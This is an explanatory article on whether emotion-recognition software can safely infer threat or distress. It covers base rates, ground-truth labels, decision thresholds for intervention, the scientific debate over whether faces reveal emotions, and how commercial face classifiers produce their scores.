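# Can automated systems safely infer threat or distress from human emotional signals?

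## What a system must get right before it intervenes

Emotion recognition software, which researchers also call affect recognition or emotion AI, assigns an emotion or mood to a person based on emotional signals. An emotional signal is anything observable that someone takes as a sign of how a person feels, such as a face, a voice, a posture, a heart rate or a choice of words. Operators of cameras, microphones, patrol robots and chatbots use this software, along with simpler detectors of noise or movement, to judge whether a person is dangerous or in distress. Some of these judgments lead to an intervention, which is any action that someone takes toward the person because of an alarm, from a message offering help to the use of force.

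A person shouting in a railway station may be angry, ill, or frightened of somebody outside the microphone's range. They may also be deaf and misjudging their own volume. On a Saturday afternoon, the most likely explanation may be a football match. Depending on the cause, the person may need an ambulance or a police officer, but in most cases it would be best to leave them alone.

### From a shout to a response

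Four things happen before a guard walks over. A device measures a signal, here the loudness and pitch of a voice. Software, or a person, infers a state such as anger from the measurement. Somebody then forecasts an act: this angry man will hit someone. Last, somebody chooses an intervention. (Under EU law the recording may already count as biometric data, which are personal data that come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice.)

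Each step can fail even when the others succeed. For example, the microphone may merge two voices into one or pick up sound from a loudspeaker. The system would then judge anger from a bad recording, even if its reasoning is faultless.

Perhaps more often, the recording is fine but the inference is wrong. In *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*, Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021) played wordless cries to 90 listeners across three experiments. Half the cries expressed something positive, such as triumph, and half expressed anger, fear or pain, at four strengths from low to peak. Listeners' intensity ratings rose with every step up in strength. But when they had to pick the emotion from six options, they were right for 58% of strong cries and only 43% of peak ones. They placed the most intense positive cries on the positive side 53.67% of the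 time, where guessing would give 50%.

Holz and colleagues checked listeners' answers against the emotion each cry was meant to express. *Loud and unclear* (Atias, Todorov and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of real events, including joyful reunions and frightening encounters. Listeners confused the two, more so as the cries grew more intense, and seeing the scene changed what people heard. Listeners in *The emotional canvas of human screams* also tended to hear happy screams as fear. A station microphone picks up the sound without the scene, so a system using it may correctly detect that someone is highly aroused and still be unable to tell cheering at a goal from screaming during an assault.

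Psychologists describe the link between an expression and an emotion in terms of reliability, which is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present, and specificity, which is how far it appears only with that emotion. Shouting is a poor sign of anger on both measures, because many angry people go quiet and many people shout for other reasons.

Even if the software is right that the man is furious, the forecast of violence can be wrong, because fury over a missed train usually ends in a complaint. A correct forecast can still lead to the wrong response, as when armed officers arrive for someone who is about to hurt only himself. Officers can also misread the scene. The US Department of Justice, in *Commonly Asked Questions About the Americans with Disabilities Act and Law Enforcement*, warns police that they may mistake disabled people's unexpected actions for suspicious or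 uncooperative behavior, such as when a driver who is told to get out of her car reaches behind her seat for a walking aid.

Misreading someone's emotions sometimes still leads to a good outcome. If software labels a lost and frightened traveller as angry, the station worker who goes to calm her may see that she needs help and give it. Whoever reads the log afterwards will credit the software.

Organisations tend to check only the start of this chain. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine automated decisions in courts, hospitals and schools. They separate a model's score from the category an organisation assigns to that score, the decision a person makes and the outcome that follows. They argue that better scores often fail to bring better outcomes. One of their cases is a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to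 infection. Its reported accuracy was above 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. Outside evaluators then found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and it flagged so many patients without sepsis that staff came to distrust it.

### What testers check the output against

To score a system, a tester compares its output with a record that engineers call the ground truth. For emotional signals, this record is usually the person's own report, what the person later did, or an observer's label, which may be only a stranger's opinion.

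Observers' labels are the most common kind, since large collections of recordings typically come with no others. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces the practice to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who relied on basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions each have a characteristic and largely universal expression. Ekman's group chose posed photographs that seemed to show one pure emotion and had people in several countries match each to one of six labels. Computer scientists could adopt this design almost unchanged by training a model to predict the label from the face. Psychologists who hold the theory of constructed emotion reject Ekman's premise. They think the brain builds each emotion from bodily sensation, learned concepts and context, and that no emotion has a fixed expression. Under either theory, an observer's label records only the observer's judgment of what the person felt.

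Several groups have measured how closely outside observers' emotion labels match people's own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then gave the posts to outside annotators and five language models. Agreement with the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models beat the human annotators on most emotions. Newer models would presumably do somewhat better, though no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the post. The comparison was also generous, because the users labelled what they thought they had expressed, which may not be everything they felt. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between customers and three outside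 annotators was about 0.21 on a similar scale.

The gap is clearer in speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that outsiders had labelled for activation (how calm or excited the speaker is) and valence (how negative or positive). They tested the models on 273 spoken monologues whose speakers had rated themselves straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against outsiders' labels of the monologues, but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Agreement with speakers' ratings was higher for valence, at around 0.3 for most of the models. It reached 0.8 on the passages that mattered most to the speaker, but the same language model both chose those passages and made the best predictions. Research monologues are very different from speech in a station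 concourse, but detecting agitation from speech requires measuring something close to activation, and the models failed to predict speakers' own ratings of it.

The timing of self-ratings also matters. In a second set of recordings, speakers in acted conversations rated themselves after watching the tape, and their ratings agreed with outsiders' labels far better (0.56 for activation, against roughly zero for the monologues). Watching the tape perhaps gave them something closer to an outsider's view. In research on people working alongside robots, *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) reports a milder gap. A vision-language model's descriptions matched observers' at 0.86 in one experiment and participants' own accounts at 0.69 in another, where participants gave their accounts only after the task had ended.

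A high score against observers' labels shows that software can reproduce observers' judgments, not that those judgments are correct. Even trained observers disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether a chatbot's replies to distressed users were acceptable agreed 71 to 77% of the time, and judging a written reply is arguably easier than judging a stranger's state of mind.

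Software that scores well against self-reports is closer to measuring what people feel, at least for feelings they can name and will admit to. Someone planning an attack has good reason to report feeling calm. Even a truthful report does not establish what a person will do. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment.

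If the question is danger, a system can be tested against what people later did, but a high score shows only that the signal went together with the act in that place and under the practices of the time. Emotion may have had no part in it, since software that flags people near a bar at closing time would also score well. The record of later behaviour is also incomplete, a problem Raji and colleagues discuss as selective labels. If a court detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial. If guards lead a shouting man away, nobody learns whether he would have hit anyone, and the case is recorded as a false alarm or a success depending on who fills in the file. Past interventions that worked also distort the record by making the signal look less dangerous than it was, while a model trained on data from before a helpful policy will overstate the danger now.

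### Ten threats among 100,000 people

Even a system with a sound ground truth can raise mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station and 10 of them are real threats, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of real threats (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless people (its false-alarm rate). Both figures would be respectable in many fields. The detector catches 9 of the 10 threats, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 99,990 harmless people. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real threats, is 9 out of roughly 5,009, or 0.18%.

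The natural fix is to have a person review each alarm before anyone acts. Suppose the reviewer has the same two rates as the detector and makes errors independently of it, meaning the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong about people the detector got wrong than about anyone else. Then, on average, 8.1 threats and 250 harmless people are still flagged after the review.

| Who has checked | Threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision |
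|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18% |
| Detector and one independent reviewer | 8.1 | about 250 | about 3% |
| Detector and two independent reviewers | 7.3 | about 12 | about 37% |
| Detector and one reviewer who passes half its false alarms | 8.1 | about 2,500 | about 0.3% |

The odds of a real threat start near 1 in 10,000, and each independent check that flags one multiplies those odds by 18 (90% sensitivity divided by a 5% false-alarm rate). But every reviewer also wrongly clears some threats. To reach 50% precision on its own at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, some 550 times lower.

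OpenAI makes the same point about spotting dangerous conversations, using the same base rate. It notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For security screening, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical case with 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a lie detector more accurate than any used in the field. Between 95 and 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent, depending on the threshold. With a less accurate test, 81% of the people flagged would be deceptive among criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, but only 0.4% among employees with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The council found that the base rate mattered far more than the test's threshold or accuracy.

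This suggests a detector could be useful for checking witness reports. If station staff used the 90%/5% detector only on people a witness had already reported, and one in ten of those reports was genuine, two thirds of its alarms would be real, mostly because witnesses had already narrowed the group.

The last row of the table is more realistic than the two above it, because reviewers' errors are often not independent of the machine's. One cause is that the same cases are hard for both. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial face-matching algorithms had wrongly accepted as the same person. The reviewers accepted under 10% of these false matches at loose security settings but over 20% at strict settings, where the only false matches left were of people who really do look alike. They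 never saw the algorithm's verdict, so they could not have been deferring to it. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches. The percentages do not carry over to emotion, because the task concerned identity and the researchers deliberately picked the hardest pairs, but it is plausible that people and machines also find the same emotional signals hard to read.

Hearing loss is a likely cause of false alarms. Up to nine percent of people have some degree of it, according to a US Justice Department guide for police, *Communicating with People Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*. That would be up to 9,000 of the 100,000 passers-by. If only one in a hundred of them set off an alarm by speaking loudly or not answering, that would be up to 90 people, nine times the number of threats. The guard who comes to review the alarm will hear the same loud voice or also get no answer.

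The other cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A medical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These drops are probably near the largest that automation bias causes, because the researchers had invented the system and first showed ten correct suggestions to gain the readers' trust. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

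Not everyone defers to AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it also cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. Specialists doing a familiar task seem better able to resist deferring than a guard with a few seconds to respond to an on-screen alarm. A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the alarm would be closer to the independence that the table assumes.

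### When acting is worth it

Low precision does not by itself rule out action. Fire brigades respond to many false alarms because a needless trip does little harm compared with a fire. Deciding when to act requires a way to weigh one harm against the other, and medicine has had one since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Let p be the probability that the person really is a threat, given everything known at that moment. Let B be the benefit of a justified intervention: how much better things go if someone intervenes with a real threat than if nobody does. Let W be the harm of a wrongful one, or how much worse things go for a harmless person if someone intervenes than if everyone leaves them alone. Intervening then brings B with probability p and costs W with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is pB − (1 − p)W. That is above zero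 when pB is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), with H, for harm, in place of W. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so both can be measured in any common unit. If B is 20, a friendly check, in which a member of staff walks over and asks whether everything is all right, might have a W of 1 and be justified above 1/21, or about 5%. An armed response might have a W of 10, which gives a threshold of 10/30, or about 33%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks an armed stop of an innocent person is far worse than that should use a larger W.

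An alarm from the detector alone gives a p of 0.18%, far below the table's threshold even for the friendly check. The exception is when W is below about 0.04, as it might be for a glance from a worker who is already there. One independent reviewer raises p to about 3%, which is still too low. Two raise it to 37%, which is above the threshold for an armed response, but this result depends entirely on the reviewers being independent, an assumption that is weakest when they all look at the same footage.

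Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, order a test between the two, and treat above the upper one. A friendly check is mostly a test. The worker who asks "are you all right?" learns within seconds whether the shouting man is having a seizure or celebrating, and p changes a lot before anyone has to consider force.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, and the same problem arises with threats. If B is the value of stopping an attack, p has to be the probability of an attack, not the probability that the man is angry. If one angry shouter in fifty goes on to attack, even complete certainty that the man is angry gives a p of only 2%, which on the numbers above is too low to justify the friendly check. Even perfect detection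 of anger can therefore fail to justify any intervention against violence.

B also depends on whether the chosen response works. Raji and colleagues borrow the example of an umbrella. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, but nobody knows that sending a guard works as reliably. When the effect of acting is uncertain, the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom acting would help most. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves a version of this in a simplified mathematical model, where the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. Loudness might predict a fight better than anything else a station could measure, yet be less useful to staff deciding what to do than knowing that the man has lost his child.

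The threshold also depends on who sets W. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how heavily the decision-maker counts the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In medicine, the decision-maker can be the patient, who bears both. In the station, the harmless passer-by bears W, other passengers receive most of B, and the operator who picks the threshold may be affected by neither. If the passer-by would weigh the harm of a wrongful armed stop twice as heavily as the operator does, using the passer-by's weight raises the threshold from 33% to 50%.

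## Whether faces reveal emotions

Psychologists have studied the face more than any other emotional signal, and emotion recognition software takes most of its categories from their work. They still disagree about whether an observer can infer a particular emotion from a person's face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the doubts most fully. Defenders of universal expressions have since replied, and the two sides now disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them.

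### The evidence for universal expressions

Basic emotion theorists usually start from six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and think that the expressions of these emotions evolved as signals. They think everyone shares the same underlying pattern of expressions, but that not every angry person scowls, because people also suppress what they feel or follow local customs about what to show.

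The best-known evidence that faces reveal emotions comes from Papua New Guinea. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen told 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people a short story about each emotion and asked them to pick the matching photograph. The participants mostly picked the face that Ekman and Friesen expected. Few of them could have learned these expressions from Western films or magazines, although Barrett and colleagues question how isolated some of the Fore were.

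Ekman also asked Fore people to show how their faces would look in such a story, for instance if their child had died. When 34 American students watched tapes of nine Fore people and chose among six words, they picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give about 17%. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) repeats the usual summary that Americans recognised these poses with high accuracy, but their accuracy varied widely between emotions.

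Matching studies in other countries gave stronger results. In 2002 Elfenbein and Ambady pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Average agreement with the expected label ran from 72% to 93%, depending on the emotion, when viewers judged faces from their own culture, and from 58% to 88% when they judged faces from another. Ekman and Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, also point to evidence from real reactions. In an early study, Japanese and American participants made the same expressions in private and different ones in public, which is what the theory predicts if customs mask a shared signal. In a survey Ekman published in 2016, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who responded thought there was compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice.

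Ekman and Friesen also developed the Facial Action Coding System (1978), which breaks any facial expression into numbered action units, each a visible movement that a particular muscle or group of muscles produces. Unit 4 lowers the brow and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. After weeks of training, coders agree with one another at about 0.80. The system describes only movement, so researchers need a further rule to infer emotion, for example that units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together (lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips) express anger.

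The way faces are coded seems to affect what coders find. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2008 summary in which all nine studies that used a less reliable, emotion-focused version of the coding supported the theory, but only five of the 14 that used the full coding did. Barrett and colleagues suspect that coders who are looking for emotions tend to see them.

Alan Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues have since made a different case for shared expressions, with far more data and without the list of six emotions. Keltner, Brooks and Cowen, in *Semantic Space Theory*, argue that people have more than 20 kinds of emotion, which blend into one another. The group used machine learning on more than six million internet videos and found that people across world regions make similar expressions in similar situations. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*,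 a study of six countries, 12 patterns of facial movement had matching meanings in all six, including those for anger, fear, pain and sadness. The result for distress was in the same direction in every country but was not statistically significant in Ethiopia.

These results mostly concern how people interpret other people's faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is more useful here because it has a better ground truth, which is what the participants said they felt. The researchers compared these reports with 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, from participants largely in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 of the 21 dimensions of feeling that the researchers found in the reports. This is probably the best evidence that faces and feelings are related across cultures. But the researchers also found "massive individual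 differences in experience", and a pattern that is clear across 45,000 reactions can still be a poor guide to a single reaction. Cowen, one of the researchers, also has a commercial interest in the answer because he founded Hume AI, which sells voice software.

### Four tests for an expression

Barrett and colleagues wrote for non-specialists who use emotion research, such as engineers, courts and security agencies. They covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Some studies recorded how people move their faces during an emotion, and others recorded what viewers infer from a face. The participants included adults in industrial countries and small remote societies, infants and children, and people born blind.

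"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" sets four criteria that a facial pattern must meet to count as the expression of an emotion. The pattern must be reliable and specific, and both results must generalise to other studies, situations and peoples. The inference must also be valid, which means that evidence independent of any observer's opinion confirms that the person is in that state. The paper adapts its cut-offs for reliability and specificity from earlier researchers, some of whom defended the view that expressions are universal. It counts a rate of 70 to 90% as strong support, 40 to 69% as moderate, 20 to 39% as weak, and anything lower as no support.

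The largest analysis available to Barrett and colleagues pooled 76 studies of spontaneous facial expressions, with 4,487 participants. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and tried to provoke emotions with stimuli such as film clips. The expected facial pattern appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, which is in the weak range, and in between 11% and 35% for individual emotions. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 37 articles, every emotion except fear produced its expected face more often than chance.

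Barrett has given slightly different figures for how often people scowl when angry, but all of them are below half. She told the Association for Psychological Science that it is about 25% of the time. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. Her own article, Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35%, which includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

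Children, too, often don't make the face expected for an emotion. In one study of situations likely to make a child angry, such as squabbles with siblings or a parent's refusal, children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16.2% of the time. In another, researchers coded online videos of children aged four to seven playing a maze game that suddenly shows a screaming, demonic face. The wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly expresses fear appeared in 38% of cases.

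People produce the expected faces much more reliably when asked to pose them. In two studies, one of students from Canada and Gabon and the other of students from five countries including China, India and the United States, posed faces for anger and fear matched the expected pattern with moderate to strong reliability. So people across cultures share beliefs about what an angry face looks like. A dataset of posed photographs records those beliefs, which do not describe very well what angry people do with their faces.

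A defender of the theory could reasonably object that film clips in a laboratory provoke mild feelings, so some of the "angry" participants were barely angry. But studies outside the laboratory do not support the theory much better. In two studies of winning judo fighters, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed the smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, in which the cheeks rise as well as the lips. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

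There is less evidence on specificity, because most studies never report how often the expected face appears without the emotion. There is even less on validity. Researchers have found no pattern in the heart, skin or brain that reliably identifies anger. Sweating, for example, can increase, decrease or stay the same. Researchers therefore nearly always rely on what participants report, an observer's judgment or their own assumption that a clip is frightening. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues could not show how often people infer emotions correctly from faces in daily life, and they concluded that nobody had good grounds for claiming to do so.

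### From a scowl to an angry person

Reliability runs from the emotion to the face, and a camera operator needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / [P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)]

Suppose 1,000 people are in a station and 20 of them are angry. If 30% of the angry people scowl, there are 6 angry scowlers. If 5% of the other 980 also scowl, because they are concentrating, have a stomach ache or cannot read the departure board, there are 49 more. The chance that a given scowler is angry is then 6 in 55, or about 11%.

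Only the 30% comes from research. The 5% is an assumption, because most of the studies that could have supplied the figure left it out. The table shows how much the results depend on it.

| Situation | Angry people who scowl | Other people who scowl | Chance that a scowler is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 2% angry | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Same station, more scowling by others | 30% | 10% | 6% |
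| Same station, little scowling by others | 30% | 1% | 38% |
| Same station, every angry person scowls | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| Complaints desk, half the people angry | 30% | 5% | 86% |

Even if every angry person scowled, most scowlers in the station would not be angry. It would help more if people who are not angry scowled less often. The absence of a scowl is also only weak evidence that someone is not angry. Of the 945 people who are not scowling, 14 are angry, or 1.5%, compared with 2% of everyone in the station.

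The same scowl is good evidence of anger at the complaints desk because the operator already had strong reason to expect anger there. Preventing violence also requires predicting which angry people will attack. If one angry person in fifty goes on to attack, as supposed earlier, and only angry people attack, someone scowling in the station has about a 0.2% chance of being about to attack.

### How answer lists raise agreement

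Much of the high agreement in matching studies comes from their design. In 83 of the 87 experiments that Elfenbein and Ambady pooled, participants only matched faces to a short list of emotion words, or words to faces. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled cannot say so if the options are happy, sad, afraid, angry, surprised and disgusted. If they choose "angry" as the nearest fit, the researcher records a correct answer.

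Word lists also help participants choose the expected answer in other ways. Until recently, most lists had only one pleasant emotion, so a participant could match a smile to "happy" just by seeing that it was pleasant. Participants also choose words they have not yet used, as in a multiple-choice exam, and can learn the intended pairs when the same faces and words are repeated. Researchers have even obtained similar agreement for invented emotions with made-up expressions.

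Adding other options changes the answers. When one experiment offered Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, the choice "feels like avoiding a social interaction", 50% chose it for the scowl and 29% chose anger. Trobrianders also tend to see the gasping "fear" face as a threat, so a security system that reads it as fear could mistake a threat for distress.

Agreement falls further when people label faces without a list of words to choose from. Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) asked speakers of six languages to label faces in their own words. The expected emotion or a synonym made up about 40% of answers for the scowl and 35% for the fear face. Another 19% of answers for the fear face were surprise. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 65% called a scowling face angry when they could use any word. But they often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry too, so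 this is weak evidence that they linked anger to the scowl in particular.

Ekman has objected to free labelling, arguing that faces did not evolve to stand for words and that researchers have no agreed way to score the answers. Both are fair points, although the first applies equally to asking people to choose from a list of words. The Paul Ekman Group, Ekman's company, also cites a study by Haidt and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States answered freely and "the findings of universality were clear-cut". People seem to agree less when they answer freely, though they still agree to some extent, and the drop seems larger in small, remote societies.

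### The theory of constructed emotion

Barrett is the best-known proponent of the theory of constructed emotion, which tries to explain why the expected facial expressions are so unreliable. According to the theory, changes in the body, such as in heartbeat and breathing, give a person a constant general feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. The brain makes sense of this feeling by using whichever concept suits the situation, such as "anger" or "embarrassment", from those the person has learned through experience, language and culture. The result is an episode of anger or embarrassment. The person's facial expression then depends on what is useful at that moment, so an angry man might scowl at a rival, smile at his boss or go blank in front of a police officer.

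Doyle and Lindquist (2017) describe people as perceiving a specific emotion in a face by combining general facial cues with their own knowledge of emotions. If that is right, people with different concepts of emotion should sort faces differently. The Penn State textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes an experiment in which the Himba of Namibia put scowling, grimacing and frowning faces in one pile, while Americans put scowls in a separate pile.

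The theory goes much further than the 2019 review, which does not depend on it. Barrett's four co-authors did not all hold the theory. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist, and Seth Pollak, who studies child development, had both published experiments on "recognizing" emotions from standard posed faces, and the review lists those papers among its examples of the habit it criticises. Barrett and her co-authors also write that the review is "not a referendum" on basic emotion theory. Someone could accept that angry people scowl 30% of the time and still think that anger is an inborn state which people usually hide. Keltner, Brooks and Cowen accept that faces vary but reject the constructionist explanation, because in their data specific emotions explain more than pleasantness and agitation do.

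A third explanation is that people use facial expressions mainly to deal with other people. Alan Fridlund sets out this "behavioural ecology" view in *From BET to BECV*. It fits the judo fighters well, as it does the Olympic medallists who smiled on the podium when facing the audience but not while waiting behind the podium. On this view, an observer may learn more from a face about what someone wants from the people around them than about what they feel, and someone alone in front of a camera may show very little.

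### Replies since 2019

Two of the researchers behind the pooled analysis in the review published a fuller version two years later, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021). It found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or roughly one episode in eight. Counting partial expressions raised this to 0.23. The correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its predicted expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted facial signals.

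Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. They argue that the link is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology. This seems right as a comment on the science, since a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected.

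A correlation of 0.30 between scowling and anger is a weak basis for judging one person. If both follow a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen people, the one with the stronger scowl is the angrier about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is larger than most effects in social psychology, but most of those are too small to support decisions about individuals, so the comparison gives a guard little reason to rely on a scowl. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* notes that correlations above zero and below one let both sides "declare victory".

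Individual experiments since the 1990s have produced conflicting results. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* describes one by Rosenberg and Ekman (1994), in which viewers of a disgusting film clip were more likely to show the matching face when they reported feeling an emotion than at other moments (0.50 against 0.30). A second clip did not give the same result. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes a test with the axe scene from *The Shining*. Of 14 viewers who reported only disgust, one showed the predicted movements, and none of the 11 who reported surprise did. Both of the viewers who reported only fear showed the predicted face, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. By contrast, *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* reports that single facial movements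 predicted nine kinds of reported experience, including fear, sadness and pain. Smaller parts of an expression may well be more informative than the full poses in the photographs.

In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), speakers on video calls reported far more anger in the condition meant to make them angry, so the method of inducing anger worked. But the anger measured in their faces did not differ significantly between the angry, joyful and sad conditions, and their faces showed about as much joy in the angry condition as in the joyful one. Perhaps they were smiling to be polite to the person on the other end.

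Researchers also dispute how much facial expressions vary by culture. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) notes that people in East Asian cultures often do significantly worse than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. Cowen and Keltner's group finds that people in Japan and the West make the same facial movements but at different intensities. A system with a threshold that suits faces in Chicago could therefore misjudge faces in Osaka, even if people in both cities share the same expressions.

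### What context adds

Barrett writes in Scientific American that people may see pain or frustration in a grimacing face shown alone, but see triumph when the same face belongs to a runner crossing the finish line. An experiment with a computer-generated partner isolates the effect of context more clearly. People played a game in which each side could cooperate or compete, and the partner always used the same strategy. People played more competitively against the partner when it smiled after competing than when it smiled after cooperating.

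Context affects both how likely an emotion was to begin with, as at the complaints desk, and how common the face is among people who do not feel that emotion. A scowl is weaker evidence of anger in a library, where many people are concentrating, than at a party. Barrett and colleagues use "context" broadly, for everything a study did not measure that might explain why faces vary, including who else is present, how someone slept, what just happened, and what their culture allows. The term therefore partly stands for variation that nobody has yet explained, and it is still unclear how much measuring context would improve inferences about emotion.

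Context can also mislead. In one experiment, people were more likely to see fear in a scowling face after reading a description of danger. A guard responding to an automated alert for aggression already expects aggression, and will probably see it in the person's face. Automation bias makes that worse.

Both camps want researchers to measure more than faces. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied to Barrett's review by proposing to study voice, posture and head movement along with the face. Barrett and colleagues suggest following individuals through many situations while recording their bodies, their surroundings and their own accounts. A system with all this information might do much better than the figures above, but a camera in a station records only a few seconds of a stranger's face, often at a bad angle.

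The two sides disagree less about the face alone than the titles of their papers suggest. Barrett and colleagues say that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that facial movements are not "meaningless". In Emotion Researcher's *Debate* with two critics of basic emotion theory, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. Elsewhere they have written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

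## Commercial face-reading software tested

Several companies sell software that labels faces with the emotion categories of basic emotion theory. FaceReader, made by Noldus, is widely used in research, and Affectiva and Eyeris sell rival products. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists driver monitoring, healthcare, advertising, surveillance and lie detection among the uses of this technology. Even people who think faces reveal emotions should want to know whether the software's labels match those of human observers, and whether they still match for faces unlike those its developers used.

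### From a camera image to a score

Most of this software finds the face, tracks points on it and sorts it into a category, according to Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*. Developers usually standardise the picture before the last two steps. For example, Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, rotated each picture until the eyes were level, cropped it to the face, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels and removed the colour. They also discarded pictures in which their detector found no face or the person had turned fully sideways, though a ceiling camera in a station will record many such pictures.

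Older programs measured features that engineers chose by hand, such as the action units of the Facial Action Coding System. Newer ones use a neural network that learns from thousands of labelled pictures which pixel patterns go with each label. FaceReader locates 468 points on the face and compresses them into a smaller set of numbers, but its classifier apparently works from the image of the face itself.

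The classifier then gives a score to each emotion, usually the basic six plus neutral. Many neural networks turn their raw outputs z₁ to z₇ into scores with a function called softmax:

score for emotion i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇)]

The seven scores always add up to 1, so some label scores highest even if the person is bored, in pain or chewing. A score of 0.9 for anger means that the picture resembles the training pictures labelled "anger" much more than those with the other six labels, not that there is a 90% chance the person is angry.

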